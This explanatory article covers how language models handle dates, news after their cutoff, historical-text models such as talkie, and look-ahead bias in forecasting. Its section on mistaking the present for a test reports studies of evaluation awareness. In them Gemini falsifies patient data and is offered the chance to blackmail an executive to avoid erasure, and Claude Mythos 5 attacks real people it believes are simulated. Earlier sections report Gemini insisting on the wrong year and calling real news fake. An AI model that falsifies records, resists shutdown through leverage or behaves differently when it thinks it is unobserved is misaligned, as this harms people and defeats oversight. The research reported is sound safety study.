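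These scores don't show that the Maduro problem had gone away a month later. The questions stated the day's date and the prompt asked for sources, which gave the chatbots strong hints to search that Wired's question lacked. Multiple choice also makes the task easier. On one day's questions in April, accuracy was 16 to 17 points lower when the chatbots had to write their own answers. Accuracy was also lower in Hindi, at 79%, where the chatbots often relied on English pages that gave different details. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today’s Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two of the researchers, adds that all the queries came from servers in the United States, which may have made the Hindi results worse.

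### What had improved by late 2026

The BBC's own results give the most direct comparison over time. The share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025. With 362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one, a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but the fall in significant inaccuracies, from 31% to 25%, could be. The comparison may understate the progress, because the earlier round used paid versions of three of the four chatbots and the later one used only free versions.

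The results from February 2026 are stronger evidence that chatbots had become good at finding the news once they searched. Suzgun and colleagues point out that when a similar test began in 2022, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60%. The two tests used different questions, but the gap between their scores is large.

Evidence from later in the year is less encouraging, though the questions were harder. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok about false claims and fake images circulating online, before and after publishing its own articles about them. In August it reported 39 major errors. ChatGPT, Grok and two older Gemini models identified an AI-generated picture of the Earth, supposedly taken on the Artemis II mission, as real, and the Gemini models repeated the error after the correction was online.

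In an error that closely resembles the Maduro case, Grok said that Zohran Mamdani was not the mayor of New York, although he had taken office on 1 January. By then this was not breaking news, and a single search would have corrected the error. OpenAI and Google reasonably objected that Full Fact had tested the models through their programming interfaces and not in the consumer apps, which can add search and a system prompt.

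All of these tests predate the models that the leading companies released in autumn 2026, which may well search more reliably. Developers have also begun to prepare their models for particular events. In the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic tells the model about the suspension of the company's models and instructs it not to deny this, which addresses the mistake that ChatGPT made about Venezuela. But this works only for events that the developer knows about when it writes the prompt, so a model still has to search to learn about a raid that took place overnight.

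## A model that would not believe the date: Gemini 3

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to Gemini 3 on 17 November 2025, the day before Google released it. When he told the model the date, it insisted that the year was 2024, according to an article carried by BusinessGhana. Karpathy showed it news articles, images and Google search results, but it accused him of trying to trick it, called the material AI-generated and described the "dead giveaways" in his images.

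Karpathy eventually noticed he had forgotten to turn on the model's search tool. Once he did, the model confirmed the headlines he had shown it, accepted the date and apologised for "gaslighting" him. It also wrote that it was suffering from "temporal shock", though this isn't evidence that it felt anything. The headlines were the same as before, but they now came from a tool that Karpathy didn't control instead of from a user who could have forged them.

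This is one person's account of one conversation, but other people had already reported the same fault in the previous version. *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a thread started on Google's developer forum in April 2025, describes a case in which a user's script printed dates in 2025 and the model attributed them to an error in the computer's clock. When the user told it that the date was 3 April 2025, its reasoning listed four explanations: a typo, a sincere mistake by the user, a test, and a clock set to the wrong year. It didn't list the possibility that the user was right. The model replied that its "internal system clock" showed 2024, although language models have no such clock. Another user warned that the model attributes faults in administration scripts to a wrong date, which sends people looking for a problem that doesn't exist.

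### Real news treated as fiction

Karpathy's problem went away when he turned on search. But in February 2026, a user of Gemini 3 Pro published excerpts from the model's reasoning. The model had search results, and in at least one case the current date, but its reasoning still treated them as doubtful.

When the user asked who leads the Department of War, the model correctly named Pete Hegseth. In its reasoning, though, it had described the news reports it found as signs of an "alternate reality or satire", because they were dated 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. When asked about the leading language models, it treated GPT-5.2 as speculative. When asked about the vice president hosting a talk show, it concluded that the search results were "almost certainly simulated". It took the date in the prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that someone was testing it. It then decided to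 answer as if the material were real.

The user reported that the final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the extra computation. In one more worrying excerpt, the model was asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far, and it treated this as a request for a forecast written as current news. A model that acted on that assumption could present its predictions as fact.

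Missing information explains only part of this. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives a January 2025 cutoff for the model, and Donald Trump won the election in November 2024. The model was therefore treating an event from before its cutoff as counterfactual.

### Why a model has a default year

Much of the text a model trains on is undated. Pages from 2015, 2019 and 2024 all use phrases like "the current champion" or "the new president". When a question contains no date, the model has to assume a year, and it tends to assume one it has read a lot about. Because it knows less about the period just before its cutoff, it usually assumes a date earlier than the cutoff.

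The training text may also teach a model that detailed accounts of years after its cutoff are hypothetical. Before 2025, anyone who described the events of 2026 in detail was writing a forecast, a plan or a story. The pattern holds for every example the model has seen, but stops holding once people start using the model. This is an inference, but it would explain why Gemini 3 kept interpreting ordinary news as satire or a scenario.

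In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) tested which year's facts Meta's long-obsolete Llama 2 gave when a question had no date. They used Wikipedia tables to make 20,148 such questions, each with at least five different correct answers between 2000 and 2023. They compared the model's answers with the correct ones for each year using F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely the words of two answers match. The largest version, with 70 billion parameters, scored highest for 2019, although its training text ran to September 2022.

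The researchers then tried to get the model to give answers from a later year. First, they used a prompt that added "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question and included five examples. Second, they fine-tuned the model on 5,000 questions with their 2022 answers, without mentioning the year. They picked questions that the model already had some chance of getting right, to avoid teaching it new facts. In a third, "adaptive" method, they trained it on the most recent answer it seemed to know for each question.

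| Llama 2 70B | Match with 2021 answers | Match with 2022 answers | Best match with any year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 19.8 | 17.2 | 55.9 |
| Prompted for 2022 | 23.9 | 27.4 | 54.1 |
| Fine-tuned on 2022 answers | 23.7 | 27.9 | 55.4 |
| Fine-tuned on 2021 answers | 29.2 | 20.8 | 56.7 |
| Adaptive fine-tuning | 23.5 | 25.7 | 57.9 |

Fine-tuning on 2022 answers raised the score for that year by 62%, and the prompt raised it nearly as much without changing the weights. The test questions came from different Wikipedia pages than the training questions, and fine-tuning on answers from random years did not shift the model's answers to a recent date. So Llama 2 seems to have stored many facts about 2022 that it wasn't using in its answers.

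A score of 27.9 is still low. The last column shows that the model's answers often resembled one that had once been right, though this is partly luck, since the test questions averaged about 17 correct answers each. Fine-tuning worked better for 2019 than for 2022. Zhao and colleagues think this is because the training text contained so little about the most recent facts.

More recent models also tend to give a past date as the current one. In August 2026, Shankar asked a range of them for today's date, and their answers roughly followed the effective cutoffs from his quizzes.

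### A model can hold two different years

Fine-tuning can easily change the year a model gives when asked for the date. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked base versions of Olmo 2 for the current year, and on average they gave years between 2011 and 2016, with about 5% confidence. After supervised fine-tuning, they gave 2023, the most common year in the fine-tuning examples, with more than 50% confidence. When the researchers added 200 to every year in those examples, the model gave 2223.

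The year implied by a model's verb tenses, which comes from pre-training, is much harder to change. The researchers gave a small Olmo 2 model system prompts that set the current year to each year from 1900 to 2250. When asked the year, the model gave the one in the prompt 94.6% of the time, but its verb tenses matched that year only 1.7% of the time. Fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights also failed to reliably change both the year the model gave and its tenses.

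The 1.7% figure overstates the problem for ordinary use, because hardly anyone needs a chatbot to write as if it were 1900 or 2250. The year implied by the model's grammar stayed between 2019 and 2030 whatever the prompt said, and it did match when the prompt gave 2029. The largest Qwen 3.5 model tested, with 27 billion parameters, matched 53% of the years. Still, the experiment shows that a model can repeat the right date and keep writing about last year as if it were in the future. Nobody has shown that this happened inside Gemini 3, but it would be consistent with reasoning in which the model mentions the date in the prompt and then calls the news from that date fictional.

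### Memory against supplied text

Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may rely on its training data instead of the prompt if the prompt contradicts real-world facts, such as with the claim that crabs are fictional. Developers who want the model to use such material should state that the supplied text is the only source of truth.

That instruction would probably make the model more likely to accept true news, but also forged news. The risk is greater now that models read web pages and email on their own, because an attacker can put false claims in a page or hide instructions there (prompt injection). A model that accepts every document is easy to deceive, but if it always favors its training data, it will reject anything that has changed since its cutoff. Training against prompt injection may have made Gemini 3 more likely to treat search results as suspect, though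 Google has not confirmed this.

Much of the problem could be solved by changing the model's starting assumption about the date, without making it more trusting. Suppose that a particular news article is 100 times as likely to turn up if the year is 2025 as if it is 2024, when somebody would have had to forge it. A reader who starts out 99.9% sure that it is 2024 will, after seeing the article, think there is only a 9% chance that it is 2025. A reader who starts out 90% sure that it is 2025 will end up 99.9% sure. Both readers are equally sceptical of the article and differ only in their starting assumptions. A language model doesn't carry out this calculation, but the example shows why Karpathy's evidence could have so little effect. Showing the model more articles doesn't help much, because one forger could have made them all.

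Gemini 3 started from a bad assumption about the date. Google released the model about ten months after its training text ended. If people use it at a steady rate for a year after release, the average question arrives about 16 months after the cutoff, or around May 2026. A model that isn't told the date should therefore assume that a year or more has passed since its cutoff, and say that this is an estimate.

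A model that resists correction about the year can still be deceived. One user in the forum thread showed Gemini 2.5 a security camera picture, and the model responded that the year was wrong. The user played along and got it to accept that the picture came from the future.

### Supplying the date

The simplest fix is to put the date in the system prompt. Users in the forum thread found that the Gemini website gave the right date, while Google's AI Studio, a site for developers, supplied neither a date nor a search tool by default. Developers can add the date themselves, but they have to keep it current. One instruction recommended for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model, is to remember that "it is 2025 this year", which became false in 2026.

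OpenAI adds the current date to developers' requests. Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the date through the company's programming interface, without supplying one, and got the right answer. When he added his own system prompt telling the model to speak French, it still gave the date, in French. Shankar says OpenAI now adds the date to all requests to its recent models, so he had to leave them out of his comparison. He also says the practice annoys many developers. It is a sensible default for most applications, but a nuisance for someone writing a historical game or trying to test the model as of a fixed date.

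Developers can also supply a few important facts. According to O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt*, Anthropic told a version of Claude with an October 2024 cutoff that Trump was president and had taken office in January 2025. An election result is a good choice because many questions about politics depend on it. daily.dev's *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* explains that Anthropic removed the line for Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, because the model's January 2026 cutoff covered the event.

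Gemini 3's reasoning in February shows that a date in the prompt may not be enough, because a model also has to learn to rely on it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a small Olmo 2 model with ordinary fine-tuning gave the year in its system prompt only 50.7% of the time. A version fine-tuned with the year in its system prompt did so 94.6% of the time, even though the year used in fine-tuning was always 2023. As with true but unfamiliar premises, developers could also include documents from after the pre-training cutoff in post-training.

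### Mistaking the present for a test

Developers test for dangerous behaviour by putting models in invented situations. The results are useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real one. Researchers therefore worry about evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, usually because the model may then behave unusually well. Gemini 3 instead mistook real requests for tests or fiction. This mistake can make a model more or less careful, depending on what kind of unreal situation it thinks it is in.

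Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this in 2026 with three sets of invented situations. In one, a clinic's patient records had to be complete for an audit, and Gemini could pass only by making up the missing data. In another, it could cheat at guessing a secret number. In the third, it could blackmail an executive who was about to erase it. An AI judge read Gemini's full reasoning and recorded what Gemini thought the situation was. Gemini behaved better than usual when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and worse when it thought it was solving a puzzle or playing a part in a simulation. In some runs it mentioned an ethics test but still falsified the data because it found the puzzle so clever.

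These results are only correlations, and a model might call something a game because it has already decided to cheat. An OpenAI experiment gives better evidence about cause. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose substantially changed its success rate, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate in the other direction.

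A model that takes the news for satire might therefore behave well, particularly if it only has to answer a question. The danger is greater when it works as an agent and can delete files or send messages, because it may act as though its actions have no real consequences. Something like this has happened for reasons unrelated to dates. During a hacking test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people outside the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that such people were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people, so the mistaken belief does not fully explain its behaviour.

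The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports an earlier result, that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified tests 80% of the time but mentioned this in only 2.3% of interactions. The 80% and 96% figures measure different things, so they do not show a trend.

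These suspicions may have nothing to do with dates. The models were in tests, and contrived details such as a conveniently timed email can give a test away. A model can also consider that it might be in a test without acting on that possibility. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a closer measure of the effect on behaviour. In 43% of Anthropic's automated audits of Mythos 5.2, and 36% of those of Opus 5.5, evidence from inside the network linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic hardly estimates how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The company's guidelines for Claude ask it to behave consistently whether or not it suspects a test, and to act as if the consequences may be real, which would also be good advice for a model that is unsure what year it is.

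To interpret a figure like 96%, testers also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If it suspected one in, say, 90% of real conversations, its behaviour in tests might be quite a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere, but if the rate were only 5% (both numbers are invented), the tests would be much less informative. Dates could affect the rates in both tests and ordinary use, since a model like Gemini 3 may become suspicious whenever it sees a recent one. Testers could easily check this by running the same scenario twice, once with dates from before the model's cutoff and once with current dates.

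## A model whose training text stops in 1930: talkie

Most models come out within about a year of their training cutoff, but talkie came out in April 2026, 95 years after its cutoff. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes how the model was trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Talkie has 13 billion parameters, so it was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio the Chinchilla rule recommends.

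The training text stops at the end of 1930 because works published up to then are now in the public domain in the United States, so the developers could use them without permission. They have released the model but not the training text, which Willison hopes they will release too.

### Reasons for such an early cutoff

Researchers want to know whether a model can do things that its training text didn't teach it. This is hard to test with an ordinary model, because it is trained on the web, which contains almost everything, often including the test questions. Text written up to 1930 contains no computer programs, so if a model trained only on that text can write one, it must have learned how from the prompt.

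Researchers can also test talkie's forecasts, because everything after 1930 is in the future for talkie but they already know how it turned out. They could also test whether a model can come up with inventions from just after its cutoff, such as Sikorsky's helicopter patent of 1935 or Turing's 1936 paper on computable numbers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Levine and colleagues don't report any discoveries by talkie.

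They also want to find out how much of what people believe about language models is true only of models trained on web text. Nearly all current models learned from the web, either directly or through other models' answers, as Olmo 3 did in fine-tuning. Comparing them with a model trained on quite different text could show which of their shared habits come from the web.

### Surprise at later events

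To test how well talkie predicts the future, the team took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured the model's loss on each in bits per byte, the unit Ai2 used in its small-scale tests, and averaged the results by decade. The loss rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, particularly those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

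Small differences in bits per byte can mean large differences in probability. If the loss on a 100-byte description rises from 1.0 to 1.2 bits per byte (invented numbers), the total rises by 20 bits, which makes the description about a million times less probable under the model.

However, the loss depends on how unexpected the wording is, as well as the event. A sentence about a satellite launch contains terms that hardly anyone used in 1930, even if a well-informed reader of the time could have expected the launch. This may also explain the plateau, since the vocabulary of 1990 is perhaps not much further from talkie's training text than that of 1970. A better test would pair each real event with an invented one described in similar words and check which the model assigns the higher probability. Levine and colleagues call their experiment an early attempt and are working on better measures.

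### Python from a few examples

The programming experiment used HumanEval, a test in which a model completes short Python functions. The team compared pairs of models with the same architecture, one trained on text from before 1931 and the other on the web. They put several working functions in the prompt as examples and gave each model 100 attempts at every problem, counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This rule is generous, because a model with only a 1% chance of success per attempt will solve about 63% of such problems.

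The models trained on old text did far worse than their modern counterparts, but improved slowly and steadily with more training compute. Their correct programs were all either single lines, such as one that adds two numbers, or small changes to an example. In the most interesting case, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places forward in the alphabet, and the model wrote the function that decodes it by changing one plus sign to a minus.

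Levine and colleagues think this suggests that the model understands inverse functions. It might, but a model that copies the example and makes a small random change could also get the right answer at least once in 100 attempts. The number of attempts with the right change would be better evidence than the fact that one had it.

### The modern twin

To find out how much training on old text hurts performance, the developers trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a collection of filtered web pages, using the same architecture and amount of compute. Talkie did about as well as the twin on tests of language understanding and numeracy, but worse on tests of knowledge.

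Nobody in 1930 could have answered some of those knowledge questions. Removing them roughly halved the gap, so about half of talkie's disadvantage comes directly from having no text from after 1930. The developers suspect that scanning errors and the mix of subjects in the old text account for much of the rest.

The phrasing of the questions may matter too. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) introduces TypewriterLM, a similar model with an earlier cutoff, and compares historical models on a set of benchmarks. Talkie's base model scored 49.8 on the original questions, 51.2 after questions on later topics were removed, and 52.3 on questions rewritten in an older style. Rewriting made no significant difference to talkie, but it significantly helped the other historical models and hurt the modern ones. An ordinary benchmark therefore partly measures how familiar a model is with modern English.

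### No fixed year

Although its training text stops in 1930, talkie is not a reliable guide to that year. Res Obscura's essay *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* gives two of talkie's answers about the current US president. One was Herbert Hoover, who was president in 1930. The other was James Buchanan, with Abraham Lincoln expected to succeed him, which would have been right for a few months in 1860 and 1861.

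This is an extreme form of the problem Zhao and colleagues found in Llama 2, because talkie's training text is mostly undated and covers about a century.

The same problem affects style. In tests from September 2026, *Chronologic* (2026) asked models to write in the style of a particular decade. Talkie did better than an ordinary GPT-4.1 but worse than OpenAI's GPT-5 models, which were also trained on modern text. Talkie tended to sound too modern when imitating the nineteenth century, probably because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period its training text covers. Training a model only on old books is evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for it to learn how the style of the 1850s differs from that of the 1920s.

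### Later facts in old text

Experiments like these depend on keeping later text out, which is difficult. A library catalogue may list the wrong date for a book, or an old novel may come in a modern edition with a new introduction and footnotes. Levine and colleagues built a classifier to detect anachronistic word sequences and used it to remove suspicious documents.

It missed some. When asked who was president in 1936 and what laws he had signed, talkie named Franklin D. Roosevelt, who was first elected in 1932, and three laws from his New Deal. It dated two of them to 1935, though Congress passed both in 1933, so it seems to have picked up fragments. The developers' account is inconsistent about whether this answer came from the released model or an earlier 7-billion-parameter version, but they say the released model knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the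 division of Germany.

A very small leak of later text is enough to cause this. If one token in 10,000 came from after 1930, talkie would have trained on 26 million such tokens, as many as in 260 books of 100,000 tokens each. In the Wikipedia data that Cheng and colleagues studied, older versions of pages outnumbered the newer ones. The leaked pages have no older versions to outnumber them, because no genuine text from 1930 names the president of 1936.

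Leaks like these could spoil the forecasting experiment by making later events less surprising to the model. They matter much less for the Python test, since a stray preface about the war doesn't teach programming. Leaked attitudes are harder to detect than leaked facts. *A Language Model from 1913* warns that social values from after the cutoff could have entered TypewriterLM undetected by its tests, because finding them would require someone to elicit particular answers and judge them.

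### Scanning errors

Nobody published digitally in 1930, so all of talkie's text comes from paper. Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns scans into text, but the older systems behind many digital archives work well only on clean pages with simple layouts. In one copy of *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, OCR turned "everything" into "everytliinff".

Levine and colleagues trained models on machine and human transcriptions of the same texts. With the same amount of compute, a model trained on the machine version performed only 30% as well as one trained on the human version, averaged over 63 tests. Correcting common errors with simple rules raised this to about 70%. The gap is large probably because gradient descent trains the model to predict every token, including transcription errors.

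Newer OCR systems built on language models that can read images are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old text. That is worse than a spelling mistake when the training text is supposed to stop in 1930. The team is therefore developing its own OCR system for historical documents and plans to transcribe the whole collection again.

### An assistant from 1930, with Claude as judge

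Ordinary fine-tuning data would teach talkie modern facts, modern prose and a modern idea of what a chatbot should be like. The developers therefore began with old books that have a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and letter-writing manuals. They turned these books into pairs of instructions and responses for supervised fine-tuning. A letter-writing manual, for instance, matches each occasion with a suitable letter, which is already quite close to such a pair.

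This was not enough to make talkie follow instructions well. For the second stage, the team generated prompts that asked talkie to summarise documents, answer questions or continue a conversation. They used online direct preference optimisation (DPO), in which the model keeps writing new answers during training, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged those answers. On prompts kept out of training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. The improvement is probably real, but Claude provided both the training signal and the ratings, so part of it may come from talkie learning to write the kind of answers Claude rates highly.

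Finally, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 hold long conversations with talkie, selected the good ones, and used them for another round of supervised fine-tuning.

The developers admit that feedback from an AI "inevitably shapes talkie's behavior anachronistically". After this training, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in listicles, the numbered lists common on modern websites. A judge that only chooses between talkie's own answers can't easily teach it a fact it has never read, but it can change talkie's style. It may also reward leaked knowledge of events after 1930, since Claude, the judge, knows that Roosevelt is the right answer for 1936. Conversations with Claude can introduce modern ideas more directly, because Claude chooses the topics.

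Someone studying the attitudes of 1930 would therefore do better to use the base model, even though it is harder to question. The developers hope to eventually use their own historical base models as judges instead of Claude.

### Other historical models

Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 in summer 2026. GPT-3 took about 15 times as much compute to train as talkie. In September their page still listed the new model as a plan, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still counted talkie among the largest historical models. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough to train a model like the original ChatGPT.

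The table compares talkie with two alternatives, Ranke-4B from the University of Zurich and TypewriterLM. The Ranke-4B figures come from a summary on daily.dev. The TypewriterLM figures come from *Pretraining Language Models on Historical Text* (2026), another version of the paper on that model.

| Model | Parameters | Historical text | Text ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 |
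| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | Before 1913 |
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 or 1946 |

Ranke-4B is much smaller than talkie, but it comes in versions with different cutoffs, which historians can compare. They could ask the 1929 and 1933 versions the same question about banks, and any consistent difference in the answers would probably come from what people wrote during the Depression.

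### Forecasts of a past the model has read about

Economists need models with early cutoffs for a more practical reason, which is to test forecasting. They usually test a forecasting method on past data, by giving it the information available in, say, early 2008 and comparing its forecast with what happened. The training text of a language model trained in 2023 covers the crash of 2008, so a correct forecast doesn't show that the model can predict. Economists call this problem look-ahead bias.

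Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, tested how much GPT-4o remembered. They gave it dates and asked for the corresponding economic figures, or gave it front-page headlines from the *Wall Street Journal* and asked for the date:

| Task for GPT-4o | Before its October 2023 cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Closing level of the S&P 500 share index, average error | 0.61% | 16.87% |
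| Unemployment rate, average error | 0.03 points | 0.26 points |
| Year of the headlines, correct | 98.5% | 28.8% |
| Exact date of the headlines, correct | 47.0% | 7.9% |

The obvious remedy, telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date, did not work with GPT-4o. When researchers told it to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly economic growth would exceed 2.5%, it was right 97.6% of the time for quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of the time for quarters between then and its real cutoff. No forecaster who didn't already know the outcomes would be right that often. For quarters after the real cutoff, its accuracy was 40%, though this figure is very rough because there were only six of them.

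Hiding names and dates doesn't reliably work either. GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the first quarter of 2018 from a transcript with the company name, numbers, places and dates removed. It recognised every such transcript from Apple, Meta and Microsoft.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues go further and argue that no instruction can solve the problem, even if it appears to work. A correct forecast could come from skill or memory, and a wrong one could be a real error or an imitation of someone who doesn't know the outcome. The model's answers alone can't show what it would have predicted without the later text.

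Researchers can still look for signs of the bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes asking the model which way each outcome went, then testing whether its forecasts are more useful for the outcomes it seems to have memorized. But by the argument above, finding no effect would not prove that the information was gone from the model, because a different question might retrieve it.

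### Twelve models with yearly cutoffs

A model that never read the later text avoids this difficulty and also lets researchers measure the bias. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every year from 2013 to 2024. Each learned from about 100 billion tokens of web text, sorted by the date a crawler copied each page. Old pages in a new crawl, which made RedPajama's knowledge stale, are harmless here because they contain nothing written after the model's cutoff.

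The researchers were also stricter than talkie's developers about fine-tuning. They had a modern model turn web pages from each year into about 60,000 questions and answers, using only words from the page and a fixed list of connecting words. A program threw out any pair that broke the rule. The modern model still determined the content of the questions, but the rule left little room for it to add later facts.

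They then gave the models 61,290 headlines about companies from 2014 to 2024, asked whether each was good, bad or neutral for the share price, and compared the answers with the next day's return. The clean version of the test used the model from the year before each headline, while the biased version used the 2024 model for all of them.

They repeated this with two other families. One came from Kelly, Malamud and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, and the other, ChronoGPT, from *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025). The table shows how much higher the next day's return was, in hundredths of a percentage point, when a model's judgment was one standard deviation more favourable:

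| Model family | Model from the year before | 2024 model |
|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, fine-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 |
| Kelly and colleagues, base | 29.6 | 32.7 |
| Kelly and colleagues, fine-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| ChronoGPT, fine-tuned | 5.8 | 0.0 |

For DatedGPT, training on later text improved the result by about 17%, so most of its apparent skill was genuine. Yan and colleagues also report a "lookahead premium" of 26.4 hundredths of a point. This isn't comparable with the 17%, because it measures the return associated with the difference between the two models' judgments. It shows that the 2024 model's judgments contain extra information about returns, but it doesn't show that hindsight nearly doubled returns.

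Some of that extra information may come from the 2024 model's slightly greater general ability rather than from hindsight. It averaged 41.8 on general tests, against 39.4 for the 2013 model, and a more capable model should judge headlines better. Yan and colleagues consider this explanation unlikely, partly because the clean models from Kelly and colleagues performed steadily after 2014. ChronoGPT's developers had earlier found only a modest bias in a similar task.

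These results are compatible with GPT-4o's strong memory for share prices. Judging whether a headline is good news mostly requires understanding language, which a model can learn from old text, while stating an index's level on a given date requires only memory. The size of the bias therefore depends heavily on the task.

### Holding a modern model to an earlier date

Date-limited models are small, and training a series of them is expensive, so researchers keep trying to get the same effect from a prompt. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested two additions to the usual instruction to behave as if the training text ended in a certain year. The model first restates its supposed cutoff in a short sentence, then recalls relevant facts from before that date, with their years, and then answers the question.

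They tried this on 900 historical events from the thirteenth century to the twenty-first, with pretended cutoffs up to nine years before each event. The model had to say whether the event had ever occurred, and the right answer was "no". They also used an existing set of counterfactual questions, in which the later event is not mentioned but affects the answer. Asking in 2019 how many passengers an airline should expect in 2020 would be a question of this kind, because a model that knows about the pandemic may give a low number without mentioning it. The table gives success rates:

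| Prompt | Historical events, Llama 3.3 70B | Counterfactual, Llama 3.3 70B | Counterfactual, GPT-4o | Counterfactual, gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff instruction only | 72.0% | 39.0% | 50.5% | 61.6% |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 82.2% | 32.6% | 25.1% | 61.2% |
| Restate cutoff, then recall facts | 89.5% | 58.6% | 66.4% | 70.2% |

The new prompts clearly helped. Ordinary step-by-step reasoning made the counterfactual answers worse and halved GPT-4o's success rate. Asai and colleagues suspect that reasoning at length leads the model to recall later events, which influence its answer.

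Even the best result is not good enough for a serious test of forecasting. If a model fails 10.5% of the time and the failures are independent, a test with 20 events has only an 11% chance of containing no failure. A model could also score 100% on the test with historical events by denying every event. The counterfactual questions are closer to real forecasting, and the models failed on those about a third of the time.

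*ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, found that ChatGPT forecast inflation about as well as established methods when prompted to forecast as if from a past date. Most of its real-time forecasts, made before anyone knew the outcome, were inaccurate and out of date.

The safest way to test a model's forecasts is to wait for the outcomes, but this is slow. By December 2026, a model with a June 2026 cutoff can be tested on only one or two quarters of new growth figures, and its developer may well replace it before there are enough to judge it.
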